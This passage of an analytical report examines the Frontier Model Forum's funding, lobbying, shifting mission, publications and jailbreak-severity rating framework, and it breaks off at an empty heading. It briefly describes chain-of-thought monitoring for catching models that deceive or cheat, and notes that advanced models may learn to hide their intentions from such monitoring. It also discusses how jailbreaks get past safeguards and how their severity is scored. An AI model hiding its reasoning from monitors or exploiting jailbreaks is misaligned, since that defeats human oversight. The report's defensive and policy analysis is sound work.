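Supporters of outside advisers can point out that the Forum deals with dangers to the public, who have no representative on its board. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a few executives and officials are making decisions about AI governance in private, without political accountability. Austin argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. The article is about AI governance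 in general, but the Forum is a clear example of companies discussing public risks among themselves.

An advisory board would make the Forum somewhat more representative. It could also improve the Forum's work, because people who do not depend on the industry may notice risks that the companies prefer not to discuss. Advisers without votes still have some power if they are well known and free to speak, since they can resign and explain why. It would embarrass the companies if a respected biosecurity expert left because the Forum had weakened a report.

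But the Forum would choose the advisers, decide what they saw, and be free to ignore them. If the advisers had to keep their advice confidential, outsiders could not tell whether it had any effect, and the advisers' names might make the Forum look more independent than it was. In 2023, Rumman Chowdhury had already doubted the value of another advisory body.

Some critics want outsiders to do much more than advise. Gadinis argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that AI companies already have internal safety systems and now need independent standard-setting and auditing. Stan lists Bill Gates and Nick Clegg among recent critics of industry self-regulation. Clegg had spoken for Meta when it joined the Forum two years earlier.

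An advisory board would be worth having if its members could see drafts before publication and publish their advice, and the Forum replied in writing. The companies would stay in control but find it harder to ignore good objections. Outsiders would need votes to share control. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly modeled their planned standards authority on FINRA, the brokerage regulator, whose board must have more public than industry representatives. If they also copied that rule, outsiders would have far more power in the new authority than they have at the Forum.

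## Who pays for the Forum, and does it lobby?

The Forum's member firms pay for it through yearly dues. Its revenue was $2.0 million in the year to June 2024 and $3.0 million the year after, which is very little for companies of their size. The Forum says it does not lobby. That is probably true in the legal sense, but it does advise the American government, and its members spend far more on their own lobbying than on the Forum.

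### Dues

Membership dues made up $2,000,000 of the $2,001,096 in revenue on the Forum's first Form 990, which Siviq republishes as data. The rest was $1,094 in miscellaneous income and $2 from investments. The Forum reported no donations or grants. Its annual report lists operating revenue of $3,000,000 for the following year.

The Forum labeled the period from July 2023 to June 2024 as its 2023 financial year in the tax return but as 2024 in the annual report. Anyone who relies on the labels could easily compare one year's spending with another year's revenue.

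The Forum does not publish its fee, but the totals suggest that each firm pays $500,000 a year. That would come to $2.0 million from four founders in the first year and $3.0 million from six members in the second. The balance sheet for 30 June 2024 also shows that the Forum was still owed exactly $500,000, which could be one company's fee. The Forum had already counted that money as revenue, because it records income when it earns it rather than when the payment arrives.

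The equal fee is still an inference. Larger companies might pay more than smaller ones, and the different amounts might add up to round totals by chance. Amazon and Meta joined six weeks before the first year ended, so they may have paid something for that year, in which case the founders paid less than $500,000 each on average. The simplest explanation is that only the founders paid for the first year, and Amazon and Meta started paying in the second. Equal fees would also match the members' equal voting rights.

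### What the Forum spent

The Forum spent $1,026,420 in its first year, about half of its revenue.

| Item | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Executive director's pay | $288,172 | 28% |
| Legal fees | $202,278 | 20% |
| Advertising and promotion | $165,105 | 16% |
| Other staff wages | $80,833 | 8% |
| Other outside services | $77,864 | 8% |
| Travel | $73,882 | 7% |
| Office space | $35,109 | 3% |
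| Payroll taxes and benefits | $32,883 | 3% |
| Everything else | $70,294 | 7% |

Legal fees were two and a half times the combined wages of everyone except Chris Meserole, the executive director. This is unsurprising for a new organisation that had hardly any other staff and needed to write its governing documents and give competitors a lawful way to work together. The advertising figure is harder to interpret because the category can include publicity and branding as well as paid advertisements, and the Forum did not have to explain what it bought.

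In its list of directors and officers, the Forum reported $88,172 in pay for Meserole, but among its expenses it reported $288,172 for officers' pay. The first figure is for the calendar year and the second is for the Forum's financial year. The founders announced his appointment in late October 2023, so the $88,172 probably covers less than three months. The two figures differ by $200,000, which would fit six months' pay, from January to June 2024, at $400,000 a year. At that rate, $88,172 would cover about eleven weeks. Siviq uses the smaller figure to rank the Forum's top salary above those of only 32% of similar non-profits, so the ranking is almost certainly too low.

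The Forum finished the year with a surplus of $974,676. As a share of revenue, this was higher than at 97% of similar non-profits, according to Siviq. But the Forum had a full year's dues and only one person to pay for most of that year. More than half of the surplus was money it had not yet received. It had $403,356 in cash and savings, enough for a little under five months at the first year's rate of spending.

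The Forum's annual report divides its spending into programmes, administration and development. The split was apparently 55%, 42% and 3% in the first year, and 61%, 35% and 4% in the second. "Development" seems to mean finding members and money, since the Forum's tax return lists its fees, membership criteria and application process under the same heading. The first year's shares work out to about $565,000 for programmes, $431,000 for administration and $31,000 for development. The Forum has not published its total spending for the second year.

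A falling share for administration makes sense for an organisation that has finished setting itself up. The Forum also published much more in its second year. Its publications list has two issue briefs from the year to June 2024, and nine issue briefs and three technical reports from the following year.

The next tax return, for the year to June 2025, should show how much that work cost and whether the Forum kept its reserve. It was due by May 2026 at the latest, but Siviq did not have it in June 2026. Websites that republish these forms can take months to add new ones, so the Forum may have filed on time.

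### How small is the budget?

The Forum costs its members little compared with what they spend on lobbying. Techstrong's *OpenAI Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms* gives federal lobbying figures for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the second quarter of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports a record $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million of that, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), leaving about $1.2 million for OpenAI.

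The table's last column shows how many days each company would take to spend $500,000, the Forum's probable yearly fee, at the same rate.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Days to spend $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | 8 |
| Amazon | $4.36 million | 10 |
| Google | $3.57 million | 13 |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | 17 |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | About 23 |
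| OpenAI | About $1.2 million | About 38 |

The six companies spent about $19.8 million on federal lobbying in those three months. At that rate, they spend as much in two weeks as the Forum received in the year to June 2025, which was $3.0 million. The comparison is approximate because the Forum may have raised its dues since then.

That quarter was not unusual. Meta had spent even more, $7.1 million, in the first three months of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Some members also spend heavily in Europe. According to *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates large companies, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together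 spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules. All of these except Apple belong to the Forum.

With $3.0 million a year, the Forum can employ a few specialists and publish their work, but it could not test every new model from six companies. The small budget does not mean that the companies neglect safety, since they do most of their safety work themselves.

The accounts also leave out the time that members' specialists spend in working groups helping to write the Forum's guidance, because a non-profit does not count donated working time as revenue on Form 990. The Forum therefore has more resources than its budget shows, but if a company left, the Forum would lose its experts as well as its money.

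### Does paying the bills buy influence?

If the dues are equal, each company provides one sixth of the Forum's income, and none can demand a larger say on the grounds that it pays more. The Forum could probably survive losing one member, since it would keep five sixths of its dues. The three-year funding commitment also makes a sudden departure less likely.

Equal dues protect the Forum from financial pressure by any one company, but not by all six together. The industry funds all of the Forum's ordinary work, so no outside funder could keep it going if the members lost interest. The staff may also avoid subjects that would annoy all the members, even if no director ever mentions money. This influence is hard to detect because the staff never write the drafts that members would reject.

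The companies' seats on the board probably give them more influence than their money does. The directors can reject a report or replace the executive director, so they do not need to threaten his budget. The fee is also so small for these companies that one threatening to leave would more likely do so over a disagreement about the Forum's work than to save money.

Rumman Chowdhury, the Harvard fellow who criticised the Forum at its launch, had recommended funding such a body through a trust like the one that controls the money for Meta's Oversight Board. If the members paid several years' dues into a trust, the staff could publish something the members disliked without risking next year's salaries. But the companies' directors could still block publication unless the board also changed.

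The AI Safety Fund is separate from the dues. The Frontier Model Forum lists the fund's supporters as its four founding companies, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who pays for work on AI risk. The Forum reported no contributions in the year the founders launched the fund, so the money evidently did not pass through it. In 2025, the Forum took over management of the fund from the Meridian Institute. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The second round alone exceeded a year's dues, so the Forum's later tax returns may show much higher totals even if its own budget has hardly changed.

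### What counts as lobbying

The Frontier Model Forum says on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying". The law allows 501(c)(6) organisations to lobby, so this is the Forum's own policy, and its board could presumably change it.

In everyday speech, lobbying can mean any attempt to influence a government. American federal law has two narrower definitions that matter here:

- In tax law, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, either by approaching legislators and officials or by campaigning among the public. It also includes contacting the most senior members of the executive branch, such as the president and cabinet secretaries, to influence their official decisions.
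- Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, it means contacting members of Congress, their staff or certain executive officials about laws, regulations or government policy. The act exempts testimony to a congressional committee and written comments in a public consultation.

An organisation can lobby under the second definition without having to register. If it uses only its own staff, it must register when it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and has at least one employee who counts as a lobbyist. An employee counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months.

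The tax definition of lobbying matters to the Forum because a company can normally deduct its dues to a business league as a business expense, except for the part that pays for lobbying. The league must tell its members how large that part is or pay a "proxy tax" itself. Leagues are exempt if they did only in-house lobbying and spent no more than $2,000 on it in the year. The Forum reported that it met this condition in the year to June 2024, which doesn't show whether it spent nothing on lobbying or some amount up to $2,000. It listed no fees for outside lobbyists and reported no political campaign activity.

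The proxy tax field in Siviq's raw data does not contradict this, although its name suggests that the Forum was subject to the tax. The question on the form only establishes whether an organisation is of a type that collects dues and might owe the tax, so any business league with paying members would give the same answer.

The return is good evidence that the Forum did little or no lobbying in its first year, but that year ended before most of its formal contact with the government began.

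### Advising the government

The Forum's publications list includes five comments to the US government, all sent after that first tax year:

- **September 2024:** on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about preventing the misuse of powerful models.
- **December 2024:** on the safety of chemical and biological AI models, for the US AI Safety Institute.
- **March 2025:** on the Trump administration's plans for an AI Action Plan.
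- **September 2025:** on NIST's outline of a standard for testing and evaluating AI.
- **March 2026:** on the security of AI agents, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the AI Safety Institute.

Four of these consultations were about technical guidance. The fifth, on the AI Action Plan, was more political because the administration was asking what its AI policy should be. But in all five cases the Forum answered public requests, and the disclosure act does not treat such answers as lobbying.

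The act also exempts Meserole's testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what the members may share under antitrust and export control law, which would benefit them. Many people would call the same request lobbying if it were made in a private meeting. The exemption makes some sense, since anyone can read the testimony and argue with it.

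There is no known federal lobbying filing in the Forum's name. This fits its claim that it does not lobby but does not prove it, because a few private conversations with congressional staff would not require it to register. The Forum does not publish a list of its meetings with officials.

The Forum may have an entry in the European Union's Transparency Register, which covers organisations that try to influence EU policy. The only evidence for this is weak. Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum — Website*, an automated fact check, cites the register as the source of the Forum's web address. An entry would not show that the Forum lobbies in the American sense, because the register also covers activities such as answering public consultations.

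### The members' own lobbyists

The member firms also lobby for themselves, sometimes on the same subjects as the Forum. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbying covered AI safety standards and cybersecurity as well as export controls. Axios reported that its lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Four of the Forum's five comments went to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, or to bodies within NIST.

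The same overlap appeared with antitrust. AI companies were discussing it in Washington that autumn, according to Gold, and Meserole had raised it with Congress a few months earlier. There is no evidence that the Forum coordinated these efforts, and companies that compete and cooperate this much would worry about antitrust law anyway.

The member companies have many lobbyists of their own. *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*, from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies in the second quarter of 2026. All of the six except Nvidia belong to the Forum. The count did not include Amazon. Demand for lobbyists seems to have grown since then. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, describes a spike in the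 third quarter as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

### Is the claim fair?

Critics can object that the legal definitions miss the most important kind of influence. Mark Fagan, the Harvard lecturer who spoke to Confino at the launch, said that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can be considered lobbying. By that standard the Forum lobbies whenever it advises an agency on what a safety test should include. Regulators know less about these systems than the companies do, so an organisation that supplies the missing knowledge can affect a rule without taking a position on a bill. It could, for example, propose a definition that its members already meet.

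On this view, the Forum publishes what its member companies agree on, under the name of a safety organisation that does not lobby, and the companies' own lobbyists can then cite it as expert consensus. At least four of the Forum's six directors work in policy or public affairs, so they are well placed to see how a report might be useful in Washington.

The Forum also has good reasons to respond to consultations without taking positions on bills. An agency that writes guidance on biological misuse or the security of AI agents needs to hear from people who have tested frontier models, and the consultations the Forum responded to were public, so its critics could respond too. Its members want different things from the government. Anthropic's chief executive, for instance, has called for a federal agency that could block the release of a model, which the other members may not want. If the Forum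 took positions on bills, its board could spend much of its time arguing about them, and the companies might become less willing to discuss weaknesses in their models.

Antitrust law probably does not explain the policy, because American courts generally protect competitors who petition the government together. The companies could have lobbied together through the Forum but, at least officially, chose not to. They gave up little by this choice, since each had its own lobbyists.

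The Forum's claim that it "does not engage in lobbying" is therefore probably accurate, but readers may wrongly conclude that it stays out of policy. It has advised the government on standards, security and the administration's general plans for AI. The Forum could prevent this misunderstanding by stating which definition of lobbying it uses and publishing a list of its meetings with officials. The list would let outsiders check private contacts that the tax return and public comments don't cover, without revealing anything about the members' models.

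## How has the stated mission changed since 2023?

The Forum's stated mission has become narrower. In July 2023 its founders wanted to promote safe and responsible AI development and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change. The Forum now describes its mission as advancing "safety and security" and concentrates on severe threats such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. It was already working on these threats by August 2024, but changed much of the mission's wording later.

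### The mission texts

The table compares four statements of the mission. The first comes from the founders' announcement of July 2023, which Google published, and the second from a progress update that the Forum issued on 29 August 2024. The third appears in both the Forum's annual report of December 2025 and its *Our mission* page as it read in September 2026. The fourth comes from the Forum's home page in November 2026.

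| | July 2023 | August 2024 | December 2025 and September 2026 | Home page, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Safe and responsible development" of frontier models | "Advance frontier AI safety" | "Advancing frontier AI safety and security" | Address risks to "public safety and national security" |
| Best practices | Identify them, and help the public understand AI | Identify them | Identify them and support standards | Identify them and support standards |
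| Research | "Advancing AI safety research" | "Supporting scientific research" | "Advance the science" | "Advance science and independent research" |
| Sharing | Knowledge about "trust and safety risks" | Information about AI safety | Information about safety and security | Information, with no subject given |
| Uses of AI | Support work on "society's greatest challenges" | Not included | Keep AI safe so that it can meet "pressing needs" | Keep AI safe so that it can meet "pressing needs" |
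| Main risks | "A wide range of potential risks" | Biological and cyber threats, and the security of models | CBRN and advanced cyber threats | CBRN, advanced cyber threats and some autonomous behaviour |

The announcement, the update and the annual report have firm dates. The dates for the web pages show only that the text existed by then, and the Forum may have written it long before. In May 2024, for example, the Forum's *Our purpose* page still consisted almost entirely of text from the launch. It covered "AI safety and responsibility" and did not mention security.

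The Forum's home page features a technical report from April 2025, so the Forum must have edited the page after that. But the page's description of the research objective still closely follows the 2023 announcement. The Forum seems to have revised its website piece by piece, so small differences between pages are weak evidence of a change in policy.

### Climate change and cancer

The Forum no longer aims to support applications of AI to large social problems such as climate change and cancer, which is the clearest change in its mission. The blogger houuya reproduced an undated earlier version of the home page in *AI Insights Frontier Model Forum*. It listed four objectives, the last of which was to help AI meet "society's greatest challenges". The current home page lists "Information-Sharing" in its place.

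In 2023 the Forum planned to support the development of useful applications. It now works on safety and leaves the applications to others. It still alludes to the earlier aim when it says that AI systems should remain safe and secure "so that they can meet society's most pressing needs".

The founders probably never had much of a plan for this aim. Their three priorities for the first year were best practices, safety research and information sharing, which left out applications. In August 2024 the Forum described its progress and plans at length without mentioning climate change or cancer. Its members also have commercial reasons to build such applications, so they hardly needed a trade association to do it.

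One Forum publication does fit the old aim, a November 2024 brief on how security professionals could use frontier models to defend computer systems. Of the founders' examples, only cyber threats were also part of the Forum's safety work.

The founders also wanted to help the public understand AI, but the mission no longer includes this aim. In August 2024 the Forum still said it was "especially committed" to sharing what it learned with the public and policymakers. It continues to publish its guidance publicly, but most of it is for specialists.

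### From safety to security

In AI, "safety" usually means preventing a system from causing harm, including by accident or by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. "Security" means protection against deliberate attacks, such as stealing a model or breaking its safeguards. The two overlap when, for example, a terrorist gets past a model's safeguards to learn about a virus.

In the Frontier Model Forum's review of 2023, Meserole described the mission as advancing "the safe development and deployment of frontier AI systems". The same phrase appeared on its *Membership* page in September 2024.

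On 14 March 2025, the Forum sent its comments on the AI Action Plan to the new administration's White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *FMF Response* (2025) describes the Forum as dedicated to "the secure development and deployment of frontier AI systems", replacing one word in its usual description.

Two weeks later, in the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, Meserole referred to "our mission of advancing frontier AI safety and security". The Forum therefore adopted the longer phrase sometime between the end of August 2024 and the end of March 2025.

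The Forum had updated only part of its *Membership* page by March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy. It still described itself there as working for "safe development and deployment", but in the next sentence it sought members with a commitment to "AI safety and security". In the 2024 version, it had asked only for a commitment to safety.

The Forum worked on security well before adding it to its mission. The founders planned to borrow cybersecurity's rules for disclosing weaknesses, and in December 2023 Meserole hoped that the AI Safety Fund would help raise "safety and security standards". By August 2024 the Forum had a workstream on protecting its members' models.

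The word "responsible" has also nearly disappeared. The founders used it and related words more than ten times in their announcement, but none of them appear on the Forum's current *Our mission* page. When the Forum joined the US government's safety consortium in February 2024, it also spoke of systems "aligned with human values". Security is a much narrower aim than responsibility or human values, which can cover almost anything a company does with AI, including how it treats workers or whether its products are fair.

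### Independent research

The Forum has two versions of its research mandate. On its home page it promises to advance "science and independent research", but on the *Our mission* page and in the annual report it promises only to advance "the science of frontier AI safety and security". The version without "independent research" was also on the *FMF Initiatives* page by October 2025.

The difference could be important because the members' own staff can advance the science without any outsider taking part. Independent researchers do not work for the companies and may publish results the companies dislike. In 2023 the founders listed "independent research access", meaning ways for outside researchers to study the companies' models, among the subjects on which the Forum would coordinate research.

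But the Forum shows little sign of having abandoned independent research. Its membership criteria still require companies to support outside evaluations, and in August 2025 it published a technical report on third-party assessments. The AI Safety Fund also continues to pay researchers outside the member firms. One recipient, the biosecurity group SecureBio, used its grant for a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory.

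The fund has become less independent since the Forum took it over in 2025. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent problems. Researchers on these projects have less freedom to choose the question, though they may be free to reach their own conclusions.

### Which risks count

The founders promised to work on "a wide range of potential risks" and to share knowledge about "trust and safety", the term technology companies use for their work against fraud, harassment, child abuse and other misuse of their services. The Forum now focuses "primarily" on significant risks to public safety and security, "including" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. This wording leaves room for other subjects, but readers would expect most of the work to be about weapons and hacking.

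The membership criteria are broader, since applicants must also acknowledge societal risks. That requirement was already in place in September 2024, and the March 2026 copy of the criteria still includes support for studies of AI's effects on society. The Forum does not define societal risks, but the term normally covers harms such as discrimination, lost jobs and political manipulation.

A company must therefore acknowledge a kind of risk that the Forum itself mostly does not work on. The Forum may want members that take all the risks of AI seriously, while spending its own small budget on a few of them. It may also simply have left the criteria unchanged when it rewrote its mission.

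### What the Forum has published

The Frontier Model Forum's publications list shows how closely its work matches these statements. By 10 September 2026, the list contained 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates, which the table sorts by main subject.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 10 September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, nuclear and cyber threats | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
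| Security of models and AI agents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| General methods and other subjects | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

A few publications could go in more than one row. The February 2026 report on cyber risks, for example, is also about safety frameworks, and the brief on distillation is about both security and the spread of dangerous abilities. Moving one or two would not change the overall pattern.

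About half of the publications cover general methods that are useful for many risks, such as how to test a model before release, set risk thresholds and measure the computing power used in training. That share has fallen, from nine of the 15 publications in 2024 and 2025 to two of the eight in 2026. The Forum seems to have started with methods and then applied them to particular threats. The rating system for jailbreaks that it released in November 2026, after the date of the list, also concerns cyber threats.

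None of the 24 titles mentions jobs, discrimination, elections, fraud or any other societal risk. The narrowing therefore extends beyond the mission statement to the Forum's publications, which have never covered the founders' "wide range" of risks.

The grants are somewhat more varied. The first round of the AI Safety Fund included research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and the second included research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and recordings. However, both projects that the Forum described in detail in its annual report were about biological threats. One was SecureBio's virology test, and the other was a set of about 1,000 prompts for testing what models know about dangerous bacteria.

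### Workstreams and their names

In August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had five workstreams: biology, cyber threats, model security, safety evaluations and safety frameworks. In June 2025 its website menu listed four, with no separate entry for evaluations. The Forum probably merged evaluations with frameworks, since its annual report lists its briefs on evaluations under that heading.

By March 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had added an AI-Nuclear workstream. The December 2025 annual report does not list it, and the Forum published a research update on nuclear security on 30 January 2026, so the work probably began around the turn of the year. The Forum still had no separate workstream for chemical weapons, although its mission statement names them.

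"Safety Frameworks" also became "Frontier Frameworks" between the two menus. The Forum had begun to drop the word "safety" earlier. In April 2025 it introduced a series of reports on "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", but the report it published on 18 June refers to "Frontier AI Frameworks". In the annual report, it also removed the word from the titles of two older briefs.

The Forum may have chosen a name without "safety" because it was easier to use for all companies' documents. Companies give these documents different names, and Meta had called its own a *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. The Forum does not seem to have been avoiding the word, since in the same annual report it described the workstream's purpose as developing "robust safety practices" and kept "safety" in the titles of its briefs on evaluations.

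### Beyond weapons and hacking

In 2026 the Forum also published work on risks that can arise without a terrorist or hacker. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief of 27 January, covers monitoring a model's chain of thought, which is its written reasoning. Developers can use this reasoning to catch a model that is deceiving its users, cheating on its task or pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

The method works best against harm that a model can only cause by reasoning through many steps, because the model then has to write those steps down. It does not catch simpler misbehaviour, and advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. Developers can also make it useless by accident. If they train a model to make its reasoning look good, the text may stop reflecting what the model is going to do.

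The Forum therefore recommends that developers measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning and report the results. All else being equal, it advises them not to train the reasoning based on how it looks, and to prefer designs in which a model has to write out long chains of reasoning. To keep the reasoning readable, a developer might sometimes have to give up a small improvement in the model's ability.

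This is much closer to the founders' original research agenda, which included supervising AI systems and detecting unusual behaviour, than to the short list of threats in the current mission statement. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, also goes beyond that list by naming "autonomous action and loss of control" among the large-scale risks, so the Forum's work is broader than its mission statement suggests.

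### Sharing information in practice

The Forum put its information-sharing mandate into practice in March 2025, when all six members signed a voluntary agreement. Members may use what they learn only for purposes listed in the agreement that relate to safety and security, such as improving their safeguards or tests. According to the Forum, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks by February 2026.

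The Forum's stated mandate is to share information among government, academia, civil society and industry, but its information-sharing agreement covers only its members. The capabilities they can warn each other about include "model autonomy", so the agreement also extends the Forum's work beyond CBRN and cyber threats.

### Has there been a single mission?

In his December 2025 *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, Meserole wrote that the Forum had pursued "a singular mission" since its founding. He defined the mission as advancing safety and security through best practices and standards, scientific progress and information sharing.

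This describes the Forum's activities mostly accurately, since the three methods match the founders' three priorities for the first year and the Forum has worked on all of them. But it is not an accurate history of the stated mission. The founders had four aims, one of which the Forum has dropped, and they did not make security part of the Forum's overall purpose. Meserole himself described the mission in December 2023 without using the word "security".

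The Forum has not explained the changes. The most obvious explanation is that it specialised because its budget was too small for useful work on cancer, climate change, fraud and biological weapons all at once. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum defended the "deliberately narrow" scope of its information-sharing agreement in similar terms. It argued that if members agree on a few well-defined risks, it can bring together the teams that work on them, and those teams receive information they can use. The brief discusses only the agreement, but the same reasoning could apply to the whole mission.

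Specialisation explains why the Forum chose only a few subjects, but not why it chose these. In August 2024 it justified its work on biology, cyber threats and security by their "importance to public safety". That is reasonable, since a successful biological attack could kill many people. Fraud and political manipulation are also harmful, but other organisations already work on them, and addressing them depends less on knowledge of unreleased frontier models.

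Governments may also have influenced the Forum. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States replaced its own AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose name includes neither "safety" nor "security". The Forum had a good reason to talk more about security if it wanted officials to keep listening.

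The timing supports this explanation for the wording. The Forum wrote to the White House about "secure development" a month after the British change, and published its first report on "Frontier AI Frameworks" in the same month as the American change. The second coincidence is weaker evidence because Meta had already used the name.

The political shift of 2025 came too late to have caused the Forum's choice of subjects. The Forum was already working on biology, cyber threats and model security in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the US and UK AI institutes still had "safety" in their names. Governments could have influenced the choice earlier, because the White House had named biosecurity and cybersecurity among the most important risks in July 2023.

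The members' interests are harder to assess. When the danger comes from terrorists and foreign hackers, AI companies can present themselves as defenders of the public. Lost jobs or political manipulation would be more awkward for them, because a product can cause either while working as its maker intended. Six competitors would also find it easier to agree that nobody should build a biological weapon than on how many jobs AI should replace.

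The brief on written reasoning is some evidence against a purely self-interested choice, since following it could make a company's models perform worse. But the Forum attached the condition "all else equal" to its most demanding recommendations and said that other considerations could override them. It declined to recommend that companies publish their models' full reasoning, because public attention might lead developers to tidy up that reasoning. This is a sound safety argument, and withholding the reasoning also suits companies that want to stop competitors from copying their models.

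The Forum's focus on biology and cyber threats predates the events of 2025, so those events cannot be its origin. The members may have chosen that focus because they could do the most good there or because it was the least uncomfortable for them. Either motive would have led to much the same publications, so the publications and their dates do not show which it was. The proposals that the board rejected would be better evidence. If the board had turned down work on political manipulation, for example, its reasons would show whether the members thought the subject belonged elsewhere or did not want the Forum to examine it.

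## Can the Forum hold its members to anything?

The Forum expects its member firms to pay dues and take part in its work, but no published rule lets it inspect, punish or expel them. Its guidance is voluntary, including the rating system for jailbreaks that it released in November 2026. Antitrust law would make some stronger powers risky. Three members have been planning a separate organisation that might have more authority.

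### What members have to do

The Frontier Model Forum requires members to take part in activities and pay dues for at least three years. Its *Membership* page lists no other continuing duties, and no audits or penalties. In September 2026, the Forum's list of publications included no disciplinary rules and no assessment of any single member's conduct.

The unpublished bylaws may well contain a way to remove a member, at least for nonpayment. Removing a company for unsafe conduct would be difficult. Employees of five competitors would have to judge the sixth company, whose own director might also have a vote. The Forum has no known inspectors, so the directors would have to rely on public information and whatever the company chose to show them.

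Expulsion would not hurt a large company much either. The company would lose access to the other members' threat reports, lose its vote on future guidance, and suffer some embarrassment, but it could go on training and selling its models as before.

The closest thing to a binding rule is the information-sharing agreement, which Meserole called a voluntary "side agreement" in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum lists nine safety and security purposes that members may use the shared information for. If a member instead used a rival's report to build a better product, the rival could presumably complain of a breach of contract.

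But these rules cover what a company does with information after receiving it. Nothing the Forum has published about the agreement requires members to report a problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. The Forum's later progress update did not state how often members had exchanged information or which companies had contributed.

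### The jailbreak rating framework

The new rating system for jailbreaks is a good example of how the Forum's norms work. Some jailbreaks get past a model's safeguards but produce nothing of practical use, while others give an attacker real help breaking into computers. Without a common scale, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, and a security team may work on a minor problem while a serious one stays open. The Forum released version 1.0 of its framework to provide one, but only for cyber threats.

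Assessors score each jailbreak in four categories and combine the scores. In July 2026, Anthropic had published a draft scale with four very similar categories. The explanations in the table come from that draft, so the Forum's own definitions may differ in detail.

| The Forum's category | Anthropic's name for it | What assessors ask |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? |
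| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for? |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack? |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? |

In Anthropic's draft, assessors add up the four scores to reach a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0, regardless of its other scores. Assessors can raise the final level if the calculation seems to understate the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it.

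Ratings on this scale can go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated high. The same jailbreak would get a 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic developed its draft with feedback from the government and with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for helping trusted security specialists find and fix software flaws. It hoped the draft would become an agreed standard. The Forum's framework followed about four months later, so it probably grew out of Anthropic's draft, although the Forum's announcement did not mention it. The Forum's staff wrote the framework with security experts from the member firms.

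The Forum's announcement did not require members to use the framework, publish their ratings or fix a serious jailbreak by any deadline. If a member decided not to rate a jailbreak reported by an outside researcher, the other members could object in a working group or on the board, provided they knew about it. But the Forum has announced no penalty for ignoring the framework and no procedure for challenging a rating, and the public might never find out about the decision.

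It would be too early to punish anyone for a wrong rating. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and whether those ratings reflect real differences in risk. Until it knows, a suspiciously low rating could be an honest disagreement. Even so, members could promise to rate every serious report they receive.

A voluntary scale can gain force when other organisations adopt it. Ferreira compared the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security specialists use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The organisation that maintains it cannot make companies fix flaws. But the payment card industry requires many businesses that handle cards to scan their internet-facing systems, which normally fail if they have a flaw that scores 4 or more. Customers, insurers or regulators could use the Forum's ratings in a similar way.

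Governments have stronger powers than the Forum. The US government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 because of an alleged jailbreak, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. Anthropic has since restored access. The company said it proposed a common scale partly so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreak risk in consistent terms. If officials adopted the Forum's scale, a high rating could have serious consequences for a member, even though the Forum could impose none.

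### The antitrust limit

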